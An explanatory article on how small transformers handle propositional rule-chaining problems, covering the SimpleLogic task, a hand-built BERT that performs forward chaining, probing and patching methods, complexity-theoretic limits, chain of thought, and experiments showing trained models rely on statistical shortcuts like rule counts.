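# How small transformers solve propositional logic and rule-chaining problems

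## What is the task, and what would count as deduction?

A transformer is the kind of neural network on which current language models run. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained much smaller transformers on artificial logic problems. Each problem lists some true statements and some if-then rules, and the network has to decide whether another statement follows from them. These problems are useful for testing because a few lines of ordinary code can solve all of them, which gives the experimenter the right answer and every intermediate conclusion. The experimenter can then search the trained network for traces of those conclusions. The aim is to find out whether the network deduces its answers or arrives at them in some other way.

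### Facts, rules and queries

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Alice is happy". A single letter can stand for it. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimpleLogic, a collection of problems whose format recurs in later work. Each problem contains facts (propositions stated to be true), rules, and a query (the proposition to decide). It also has a label, the correct answer, which the network receives only in training.

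A rule has the form A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, where ∧ means "and" and → "implies". The propositions on the left are its premises, and B is its conclusion. The query is provable if it is a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable. In SimpleLogic, each proposition applies an adjective to Alice, and the rules don't depend on what the adjectives mean, so "happy" may imply "complicated". A problem has 5 to 30 propositions and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three premises.

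The label "False" means only that the query is not provable. Nothing in such a problem can show that Alice is *not* happy.

Rules of this form are definite clauses. They belong to the slightly wider family of Horn clauses, and much of the literature uses the two names interchangeably. Researchers use definite clauses because unrestricted propositional logic is too hard. Deciding whether any assignment of truth values satisfies an arbitrary formula is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. A rule such as "A implies B or C" forces a solver to consider B and C as separate cases, and n such rules can produce 2ⁿ combinations. With definite clauses, a solver never has to guess, and any proposition it establishes stays established.

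Vompa and Tammet (2026) note in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that a solver can settle problems of this kind in linear time. It counts each rule's missing premises and lowers the count whenever it establishes one, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the problem. They add that the problem is P-complete, which means that the work is very hard to spread efficiently over many processors in the worst case. This is a complication for transformers, which do most of their work in parallel.

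### A worked example

In this example, the facts are A and C, the rules are A→B, B∧C→D, D→E and F→E, and the query is E. In each round, forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are all established. It stops when a round adds nothing new. The table shows what happens with both facts and after C is deleted.

| Round | Facts A and C | Fact A only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B adds B | A→B adds B |
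| 2 | B∧C→D adds D | nothing new |
| 3 | D→E adds E | – |
| Answer | E is provable | E is not provable |

The two versions have the same four rules and the same query. They differ in one fact, which does not mention E but changes the answer. A network that estimated the answer from the number of rules, or from how often E occurs, would give the same answer for both and get one wrong. The rule F→E is a decoy because its conclusion is E but nothing supports F.

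Backward chaining starts from the query. To prove E, a solver needs D or F. F is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, so that route fails. D needs both B and C. C is a fact, and B needs A, which is also a fact, so the proof is complete. Working backward limits the search to rules that could matter for the query, whereas forward chaining also derives everything else that follows from the facts. But the solver has to keep track of the alternatives it hasn't tried, and it must detect loops created by rules like A→B and B→A. A solver can also combine rules before using any facts, for instance merging B∧C→D and D→E into B∧C→E. All of these procedures give the same answers when carried out in full.

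Proof depth is the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to settle the query. A query that is itself a fact has proof depth 0, and E in the intact problem has proof depth 3. Papers define depth differently for unprovable queries. Vompa and Tammet count the rounds until no new conclusions can be drawn, which gives 1 for the version without C. Zhang and colleagues count backward from the query to the point where each attempted proof fails, and take the largest such count. The attempt through F fails one step back and the attempt through D fails at C, two steps back, which gives 2 for the same problem. This difference matters in experiments because Vompa and Tammet found that random problems balanced on the backward count are still unbalanced on the forward count, and a network can use that imbalance to guess the label.

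In logic, a query follows from the facts and rules, or is *entailed* by them, if it is true under every assignment of truth values that makes all the facts and rules true. This definition does not refer to proofs. A procedure is sound if everything it declares provable is entailed, and complete if it declares every entailed query provable.

Forward chaining is sound and complete. It is sound because each step applies a rule whose premises are already established. To show that it is complete, we can make everything on its final list true and everything else false. This assignment satisfies every rule, because a violated rule would have all its premises on the list and its conclusion off it, and forward chaining would have applied that rule before stopping. Any proposition missing from the list is therefore false in an assignment that satisfies the whole problem, so it does not follow from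 the problem.

Answering "provable" after C is deleted violates soundness. Stopping after two rounds of the intact problem and answering "not provable" violates completeness. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not provable" is sound.

### What happens inside a transformer

A problem enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words, letters or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (256 in Vompa and Tammet's standard eight-layer model). This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

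Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query vector at one position with the key vectors at the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

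Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. (The query vector is unrelated to the query of the logic problem.) Unlike attention, the MLP works on one position at a time and has no access to the others.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it performs forward chaining, with attention looking up which premises are established and the MLP applying the rule. For example, the position that stores the rule B∧C→D has a vector containing a code for each of the three propositions and, beside each code, a flag for "established". One head uses the code for B as its query vector, and the key vectors at other positions are the codes of conclusions. The best match is the position that stores A→B, and its value vector carries the flag for B. Another head does the same for C. The layer adds both flags to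 the residual stream, and the MLP then switches on the flag for D only if all the premise flags are on. This completes one round of forward chaining, and the next layer can pass the flag for D to the position that stores D→E.

Whether this works also depends on which positions a head can read. With causal attention, as in the GPT family, each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Suppose the text lists B∧C→D before A→B. The position of B∧C→D then cannot receive the information that B is established, so a later position has to combine that fact with the rule. Bidirectional attention lets every position read every other, so the order of the rules matters much less. BERT, the language model that Zhang and colleagues trained, is bidirectional. Vompa and Tammet's preferred design uses bidirectional attention over the problem statement and causal attention over the model's output.

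### Probes and patching

A linear probe tests whether information can be read from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. To look for the intermediate conclusion D, an experimenter records the residual stream at some layer for thousands of problems, labels each problem by whether D is provable, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the recorded vectors. High accuracy on new problems means that the residual stream at that layer contains information about whether D is provable, in a form that a linear classifier can read.

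A high probe score does not mean that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation reads. A low score is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier misses. A more powerful probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading off the network's solution, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) points out. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the choice of classifier and the choice of baseline among the standing criticisms of the method. The baseline is especially important for logic problems, because if provable queries tend to come with more rules, a probe can score well on "is E provable?" by picking up the number of rules.

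Intermediate conclusions are better to probe for than the final answer. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network can merge A→B and B→C into A→C without marking B as proved. A probe that recovers B is therefore evidence, though only correlational, that the network chains rules rather than merging them.

Activation patching intervenes on the network by overwriting its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the worked example, the experimenter would prepare two problems of equal length, the intact one and a copy in which an irrelevant fact G replaces C. They would run the network on the intact problem and save its activations. They would then run it on the altered problem, overwrite one activation (say, the output of one attention head at one position) with the saved value, and check whether the answer moves from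 "not provable" towards "provable". Repeating this for each head and position shows where the presence or absence of C affects the answer.

Copying an activation from the intact run into the altered run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is *necessary* to maintain it. The two tests can give different results when a rule has several premises. Suppose the altered problem lacks both A and C. Restoring only the activation that carries B doesn't restore the answer, because B∧C→D still lacks C, and restoring only C fails because B is missing. But damaging either one in the intact run breaks the proof. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that an automated search that restores components one by one, and discards any that seem to make no difference, can keep only one of the two premises.

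But if F were also a fact, E would have two separate proofs, and damaging one would leave the answer unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda report this kind of redundancy in language models, where backup heads partly compensate when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

Unlike probing, patching gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the two inputs and only for the kind of problem tested. It will not detect a head that matters equally for both inputs, such as one that picks out the query. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore calls for four results before anyone claims to have found a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation (switching the components off) should destroy it, replacing the components with something simpler should preserve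 it, and the effect should hold on examples not used in the search.

### Two tests for deduction

Researchers check a claim that a network deduces in two ways. The first is behavioural and tests whether the answers stay right however the experimenter draws the problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to reason should solve examples from any sampling method, because whether a conclusion follows from the facts and rules does not depend on how the problem was generated. They use two main methods, Rule-Priority, which draws facts and rules first and then computes the answer, and Label-Priority, which fixes the answers first and then draws rules that fit them. A sharp drop in accuracy from one to the other is strong evidence against deduction. Success on both is weaker evidence for it, because the model might still fail on a sampling method nobody has tried.

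The other test is whether the steps inside the network match those of a sound procedure. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) give explicit conditions for this in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. After each stage, the network's state should translate into the proposed algorithm's state at that point, and replacing a stage of the network with the corresponding stage of the algorithm should not change the output. Both conditions must hold with probability at least 1−ε, where ε is a small error rate, on inputs from a stated distribution. Palumbo and colleagues also check whole sequences of stages, since small errors can accumulate.

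A model can pass the behavioural test without passing the internal one. SimpleLogic is finite, so a lookup table with an entry for every problem would answer perfectly without deducing anything. Such a table would be impractically large, but trained models can also reach correct answers without chaining rules. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether formulas with at most five variables are satisfiable, and concluded that it runs through the possible truth assignments. That is a legitimate procedure, but the correct answers alone would not have distinguished it from rule-chaining. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple Boolean functions, such as "exactly one of two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Several incompatible algorithms fitted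 the same network perfectly, even when the comparison included its internal states.

An internal match does not guarantee right answers either, partly because it depends on how network states are translated into algorithm states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score on a standard matching test even though they could not do the task. Allowing only linear translations removes this problem but requires assuming that the network stores its information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do not always do so.

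A network that performs deduction can still give a wrong answer when a problem needs too many steps. The network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand performs forward chaining by design, so each of its steps is sound. But with n layers, it is guaranteed to work only on problems that need at most n−2 steps, which is ten for the twelve-layer version of BERT. If a proof needed a chain of twenty rules, the twelve-layer network would apply valid rules until it ran out of layers, then wrongly answer that the query is not provable.

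## Could a transformer carry out the deduction at all?

A transformer can carry out the deduction in SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues proved this by designing a network by hand and showing that n layers are enough for n−2 steps of reasoning. They also implemented it in code with the same architecture as the twelve-layer BERT-base, and it solved every problem up to proof depth 10. SimpleLogic only goes up to depth 6, so eight layers would have been enough.

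The construction is worth going through in detail, because researchers who open up trained networks look for machinery of this kind.

### One record per rule

Each of the 150 adjectives used as propositions gets a signature, a fixed list of about 60 numbers that identifies it. To compare two signatures, the network takes their dot product (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results). A signature's dot product with itself is 1. Zhang and colleagues drew signatures at random until every pair of different ones had a dot product below 0.5, which took at most 200 attempts. These dot products can't all be 0, because 150 signatures can't all be perpendicular to each other in 60 dimensions, but the construction only needs a safe gap between matching and different signatures.

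The first layer turns the text into records. A record has four slots, three for premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature and a truth flag (1 for "established", 0 otherwise). With 64 numbers per slot, a record takes up 256 of the 768 numbers in BERT-base's residual stream, and the other 512 stay at zero.

The network stores each rule's record at the separator token after the rule. If a rule has fewer than three premises, the network fills the empty slots with a dummy premise that is always true, so A→B becomes A∧True∧True→B. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy premises. The query E becomes the rule E→E, which gives the network a place to collect the answer. This rule's record is stored at the first position of the input, where BERT normally produces its classifications.

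The network also stores the record False→P at each word where a proposition P occurs as a premise. This rule can never apply, and its purpose only becomes clear from how the attention heads work.

### Looking up the premises

Every reasoning layer uses three attention heads, one per premise slot. Each head compares its premise with the conclusions of all the records and copies the truth flag of the best match. The score for a premise and a conclusion is

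$$\text{score}=\beta\left(\text{sig}_{\text{premise}}\cdot\text{sig}_{\text{conclusion}}+\tfrac{1}{4}\,v\right)$$

where v is the truth flag of the conclusion and β is a large constant. If the two propositions differ, the score stays below 3β/4, even when the flag is on. If they are the same and the flag is off, the score is β. If they are the same and the flag is on, it is 5β/4.

The softmax function turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Zhang and colleagues require β to exceed 300 ln 10, or about 691. A head divides its scores by √64 = 8, so a gap of β/4 between two scores becomes about 21.6. This gives the better match more than two billion times the weight of the worse one, so in practice the head attends only to the best matches.

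The bonus of ¼ for a true match lets one successful rule establish a proposition. In the worked example from the previous section, E is the conclusion of D→E, of the decoy F→E, and of the query record E→E. Suppose the network has just established E through D→E. Without the bonus, all three records would match E equally well, and the head would average one flag that is on with two that are off, giving a reading of 1/3. With the bonus, D→E matches best and gets almost all of the head's attention, so the reading is almost exactly 1. If several rules for E had succeeded, the head would average several ones and still get 1. The lookup therefore computes an "or" over all the ways of establishing a proposition.

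Attention weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot return "no match". The records of the form False→P solve this problem. In the worked example, F is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. If no record had F as its conclusion, the head would attend to the closest wrong proposition, and the bonus would favour one whose flag is on. The head could then read A's flag and treat F as established. The record False→F matches F perfectly, outscores every wrong proposition and always has its flag off, so the head reads 0.

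### Checking that all premises hold

The heads add their readings to the truth flags in the premise slots. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a reading between 0.8 and 1 for an established premise and between 0 and 0.2 for any other. The MLP adds the three readings to get s, and sets the truth flag of the conclusion to

$$10\,[\text{ReLU}(s-2.3)-\text{ReLU}(s-2.4)]$$

where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

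The formula is an "and" with three inputs, and its two thresholds fit the worst cases. If all three premises are established but each is read as only 0.8, then s = 2.4 and the formula returns 10 × (0.1 − 0) = 1. If two premises are read as 1.0 and a missing one is read as 0.2, then s = 2.2 and the formula returns 0. Above 2.4 both terms grow at the same rate, so the output stays at 1.

The MLP also turns readings of 0.8 into exactly 1, so small errors in one layer don't build up over the next ten. It then sets the premise flags back to 0. Otherwise the residual stream would add the next layer's readings to the old ones, and one premise read twice could be counted as two.

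### The worked example, layer by layer

The intact problem has the facts A and C and the query E. The first layer writes the records and switches on the flags of A and C. The table gives s for each rule in later layers, with readings rounded to 0 or 1. A rule's conclusion counts as established once s reaches 3.

| Layer | A→B | B∧C→D | D→E | F→E | E→E (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
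| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In layer 2, the record for B∧C→D gets 1 for C and 1 for its dummy premise but nothing for B, because the flag for B only comes on at the end of that layer. The record gets the 1 for B in layer 3. The proof is complete after layer 4, and layer 5 carries the result to the query record, where the output layer reads it. A proof of depth 3 therefore takes five layers, in line with the theorem. In a twelve-layer network, the remaining layers repeat the same checks without changing anything.

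Without the fact C, the only record that matches C is False→C. The sum for B∧C→D is 1 in layer 2 and 2 from layer 3 on. D never turns on, and the query record stays at 2.

Circular rules do no harm. A→B and B→A cannot establish each other, because both flags start at 0 and neither rule can move first.

All the reasoning layers have identical weights, so deeper proofs need more copies of the same layer but not a new kind of layer.

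### Why no fixed number of layers is enough

The hand-built network uses a whole layer for each round of forward chaining. It misses proofs beyond depth 10, but a different twelve-layer network might go deeper, for instance by combining rules in parallel. An argument that covers every possible setting of the weights has to come from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires.

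The argument compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in bits and output one bit. (Interpretability researchers also use "circuit" for a component inside a trained model, but that is a different meaning.) A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it acts as an "or" when k = 1 and as an "and" when k equals the number of inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length).

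The hand-built network already resembles such a circuit, since each of its reasoning layers amounts to a level of "or" gates followed by a level of "and" gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that threshold circuits with a fixed number of levels can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided its numbers are not too precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, outlines the usual proof. For each part of a layer, one designs a small circuit that computes the same thing. The averages in the attention heads are the part that requires threshold gates. One then stacks the circuits for all the layers, and because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of levels.

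Horn satisfiability seems to lie outside TC⁰. It is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a given set of Horn clauses true. This is the provability question in another form, because E is provable exactly when adding the clause "E is false" makes the set impossible to satisfy. The problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and "complete" means that every problem in P can be translated into this one with little computation.

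The translation is easy to picture. One can unroll any polynomial-time computation into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, then describe that circuit with facts and rules. Each wire x gets two propositions, "x is 1" and "x is 0". An "and" gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes three rules:

- "x is 1" ∧ "y is 1" → "z is 1"
- "x is 0" → "z is 0"
- "y is 0" → "z is 0"

A "not" gate becomes two rules that swap the values. The circuit's input bits are the facts, and the query is whether the last wire is 1. Forward chaining then evaluates the circuit level by level, so a circuit with a thousand levels can require a proof a thousand rounds deep.

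If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could answer every such query, every polynomial-time computation could therefore be done in a fixed number of levels, and TC⁰ and P would be the same class. Complexity theorists believe that P is much larger, but nobody has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Merrill and Sabharwal include Horn satisfiability among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly if the two classes differ.

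They suggest that this limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers quick to train. Transformers process all positions at once, and any equally parallel architecture should have a similar limit. They also mention that the limit might help learning by narrowing what a network can compute, but they have no evidence for this.

### What the limit assumes

The theorem assumes that precision is limited to a number of bits proportional to log n for an input of n tokens, which is enough to store the position of any token. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a fixed number of bits makes the model weaker still, because a head can then no longer spread its attention evenly over a very long input. Unlimited precision would make the model stronger, and some early proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied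 on it, but no physical network has it.

The impossibility result applies to inputs of unbounded length. SimpleLogic problems have at most 30 propositions, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. A fixed network can solve every problem up to some size, but we don't yet know how large that size is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough for a simpler problem, whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Provability reduces to this problem when every rule has a single premise. Their construction handles graphs of up to 128 nodes with 32 layers and up to 2.1 billion nodes with 80, because the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. Logarithmic growth is probably not enough for rules with several premises. A network whose layers grow logarithmically runs in very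 few parallel steps, so if it could handle such rules, Horn satisfiability would belong to NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve extremely fast. NC would then equal P, which is as doubtful as TC⁰ equalling P. Vompa and Tammet point out that if the network were widened instead of deepened, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

The limit also concerns only whether a transformer can solve every problem correctly. A network that gets 99.9% of randomly drawn problems right is consistent with the theory, since the hard instances may be rare. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers only models that answer directly, not ones that read their own output before answering.

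### What written steps add

When a model writes out a chain of thought, each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read everything written so far. The number of passes can therefore grow while the number of layers stays fixed. In the worked example, a model could write "B", then "D", then "E", applying only one rule in each pass. A very small network is enough for this. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proves that one layer with one attention head, and vectors with twice as many entries as there are propositions, reproduces forward chaining if it adds the updated list of established propositions to its input after every round. However, a given set of weights works only up to some maximum input length.

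How much power the steps add depends on how many the model may take. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed three cases:

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What the model can decide |
|---|---|
| proportional to log n | little more than with no steps, and no P-complete problem under standard assumptions |
| proportional to n | everything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
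| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Horn satisfiability is in P, so polynomially many written steps are enough to settle every Horn problem of every size with one fixed network.

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one move. The network can't hold the whole tape in its vectors, so it reconstructs the part it needs from the record. It adds up all past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then. A fixed number of layers is enough, however long the record gets.

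The construction changes the standard architecture in three ways. Attention heads split their weight equally among the best matches and give the rest none, each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and the network can normalise selected parts of a vector separately. The number of bits again grows with the logarithm of the length, which now includes the written tokens. The upper limits in the table hold with or without the three architectural changes.

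*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a related theorem for numbers of fixed precision. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. All T gates can form a single chain, whereas the number of layers limits how many gates can come one after another when the transformer answers directly.

More steps keep adding power beyond this point. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that raising the limit from r(n) steps to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero and any reasonable r(n) of at least n, always makes more problems solvable. Unlike the argument about direct answers, this result does not depend on an unproved separation between complexity classes. However, it only guarantees that such problems exist. Deduction with Horn rules is unlikely to need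 very long chains, because an ordinary program can solve Horn problems in linear time.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All of these results are about which weights exist. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little to lower the error on some examples. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not settle whether this process arrives at weights like theirs.

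Training is unlikely to arrive at the hand-built network's weights, partly because its "and" formula responds to changes in s only between 2.3 and 2.4 and is flat everywhere else. For most inputs, a small change to the weights therefore leaves the error unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. This argument applies only to these particular weights, since others could carry out the same procedure more smoothly.

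Vompa and Tammet cite theoretical results that gradient descent, the standard training method, can need exponentially many updates to teach a model to give the result of a serial computation directly, whereas a model also trained on written steps can learn the computation efficiently. In the experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, however, transformers learned to imitate finite-state machines with about as many layers as the theory predicts they need.

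In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) studied a harder problem, 3-SAT, which is NP-complete and requires a solver to guess truth values and backtrack when a guess fails. They built a transformer by hand that decides 3-SAT by writing out steps, then trained other transformers on the steps it produces. The trained models did well on problems drawn differently from the training data, as long as the problems were of a size they had seen, but did poorly on longer ones. Their theorem allows different weights for different problem sizes, so it doesn't show that one set of weights can handle every size. The poor results on longer problems are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem of a gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn.

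The BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained has the same architecture as the hand-built network, which solves every problem in SimpleLogic. So when the trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic problems sampled by a different method from its training problems, the reason cannot be too few layers or too little capacity.

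## Does training produce deduction or statistical shortcuts?

The first experiments suggested that training produces deduction. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge whether a statement followed from facts and rules written in plain English. The model got 99% of new problems right. They proposed that transformers could act as limited "soft theorem provers" that work directly on ordinary sentences instead of formulas. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues used SimpleLogic to argue that a model can get near-perfect scores like these without deduction.

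### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Clark and colleagues used the name RuleTaker for their models, and it also refers to their dataset. A program randomly generated each problem, with 1 to 16 facts about a few characters and 1 to 9 rules such as "Big people are rough". The correct answers came from forward chaining, and any statement it could not derive counted as false. Half of the problems contained negation, which SimpleLogic leaves out.

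Most impressively, a model trained on proofs up to depth 3 got 97.6% of questions right at depth 5. A model trained only up to depth 2 did much worse, with 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5. A third model, trained only on looking up stated facts, scored 11.2% at depth 5, far below chance, because it had learned to answer "false" to everything the text did not state outright, and most questions at that depth were about provable statements.

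Clark and colleagues left open whether the successful models were reasoning. They claimed only that the models give the same outputs as a formal reasoner for the same inputs, and two of their own tests found exceptions.

In one test, researchers took provable queries, deleted one sentence of the problem at a time, and ran the model again. Deleting a sentence that every proof needs should change the answer from "true" to "false". This happened in 81% of the cases where the model had first answered correctly. In the other 3,895 cases, the model still answered "true" although the query was no longer provable. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time. A model that relied partly on a problem's general appearance would show the same pattern, since deleting one sentence out of about nineteen barely changes that appearance.

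The other test used rules written by people. On a set of twelve rules about an electrical circuit, the model trained on proofs up to depth 5 scored only 76.7%, while a model trained on proofs up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors of the models trained on deeper proofs were on queries that matched the conclusion of a rule whose premises did not hold, such as a query E supported only by the decoy F→E. The training data rarely contained the kind of decoy that caused these errors.

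*ProofWriter* (2020) built long proofs differently. The system generates a conclusion that follows in one step, together with its proof, adds the conclusion to the text, and repeats. Each pass only has to apply one rule, so success with this method is weak evidence that a network can answer directly, which requires completing the whole chain in a single pass.

### Two ways of drawing the same problems

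Zhang and colleagues removed most of the other possible reasons for failure. Every SimpleLogic problem uses the same sentence templates, and the adjectives carry no meaning, so failures can't come from misunderstanding the English. They had also shown, with a hand-built BERT, that the architecture can solve these problems. They still had to choose the training problems.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators that cover both small and large problems. If they had given every possible problem the same probability, over 99.99% of the sample would have had 30 propositions and 120 rules, because there are vastly more large problems than small ones.

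Rule-Priority (RP) works like this:

1. Draw the number of propositions, n, between 5 and 30, and pick that many adjectives from the vocabulary of 150.
2. Draw the number of rules, up to 4n. For each rule, pick one to three propositions as premises and a different one as the conclusion.
3. Draw the number of facts, up to n, and pick the facts.
4. Pick a query, and compute the answer by forward chaining.

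Label-Priority (LP) starts from the answers:

1. Pick the propositions as in RP and arrange them in levels, at most n/2 of them.
2. Label each proposition true or false at random.
3. For each proposition above the first level, add a rule whose premises come from the previous level and have the same label as the conclusion.
4. Add random rules between any levels, but reject a rule if all its premises are true and its conclusion is false.
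5. Make the true propositions of the first level the facts, and pick a query. Its label is the answer.

LP's labels are always correct, even though it never runs forward chaining. The true propositions in the first level are facts. Each true proposition in the second level is the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all true propositions from the first level, so it is provable. The same argument applies to each later level. No false proposition is provable, because the generator never adds a rule that leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

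Suppose there are three levels with two propositions each: A and F, then B and G, then D and H. A, B and D are true, and the others are false. The generator might add the rules A→B and B→D between true propositions, F→G and G→H between false ones, and A as the only fact. D and H each stand at the end of a chain of two rules, but only D is provable, because A is a fact and F isn't. The generator could also add A∧G→H as one of its random rules, but it would reject A→H.

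In an RP problem with 30 propositions and 30 rules, a given proposition has about a 36% chance of not being the conclusion of any rule. Such a proposition is provable only if it is given as a fact, so a network can answer many RP queries without following any chain. This shortcut fails on LP, where every proposition above the first level, true or false, is the conclusion of at least one rule.

### What BERT learned from each

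Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 problems with RP, 80,000 for each proof depth from 0 to 6, and did the same with LP. They trained one BERT-base model on each set and tested both models on both kinds of problem. Either generator can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so neither model was tested on problems that its training generator could not produce.

They trained a third model on a mixture of RP and LP and tested it on LP\*, a variant of LP with more alternative proofs. Vompa and Tammet describe the two changes that turn LP into LP\*. First, the rule that the generator adds for each false proposition may now have some true premises, as long as at least one is false. Second, the random rules now lead from the same or later levels back to true propositions, which creates more loops.

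Each column of the table gives one model's accuracy, in percent, on one kind of problem. A coin toss would score 50.

| Proof depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
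| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

All three models are close to perfect on familiar problems but get many unfamiliar ones wrong. The LP-trained model's errors are the most informative. It answers LP problems of proof depth 1 without measurable error, but gets only 66.9% of RP problems right at that depth, where a single round of forward chaining is enough. Its accuracy on RP falls to 53.0% at depth 2 and climbs back to 69.2% at depth 6. If the model were chaining rules but running out of steps, its accuracy would fall with depth and not recover. The recovery suggests that deeper RP problems have some features that happen to suit what the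 model learned from LP, though Zhang and colleagues did not look for them.

The LP\* result makes it less likely that more varied training data would fix the problem. LP may have contributed to the problem because, in the rules it adds in its third step, all premises have the same label as the conclusion. A network could therefore get the conclusion right by checking only one premise. LP\* breaks this pattern for false conclusions. LP's random rules also break it, but less systematically.

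### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

To explain how a model can be nearly perfect without deducing, Zhang and colleagues looked at how well the answer can be predicted without reading the rules. In RP, the number of rules alone is a strong clue to the answer. About half of the queries are provable in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80.

The reason is that entailment is monotonic, which means that adding facts or rules to a problem can never make a provable query unprovable. Suppose that the propositions, facts and query are fixed and a generator adds random rules one at a time. A query that is provable after r rules is still provable after r+1, and the extra rule may rescue one that wasn't. So

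$$\Pr(\text{provable}\mid r+1\text{ rules})\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{provable}\mid r\text{ rules}).$$

The same holds for facts, which are rules without premises. Rule length should work in the opposite direction, because a rule applies only if all its premises hold. If each premise held independently with probability 0.6, a rule with one premise would apply 60% of the time and a rule with three premises about 22%. Zhang and colleagues measure length with what they call the branching factor, the average number of propositions per statement:

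$$\text{branching factor}=\frac{\text{facts}+\text{total length of rules}}{\text{facts}+\text{rules}}$$

Here a fact counts as one proposition, and a rule's length includes its conclusion. In RP, a query is less likely to be provable as this number rises.

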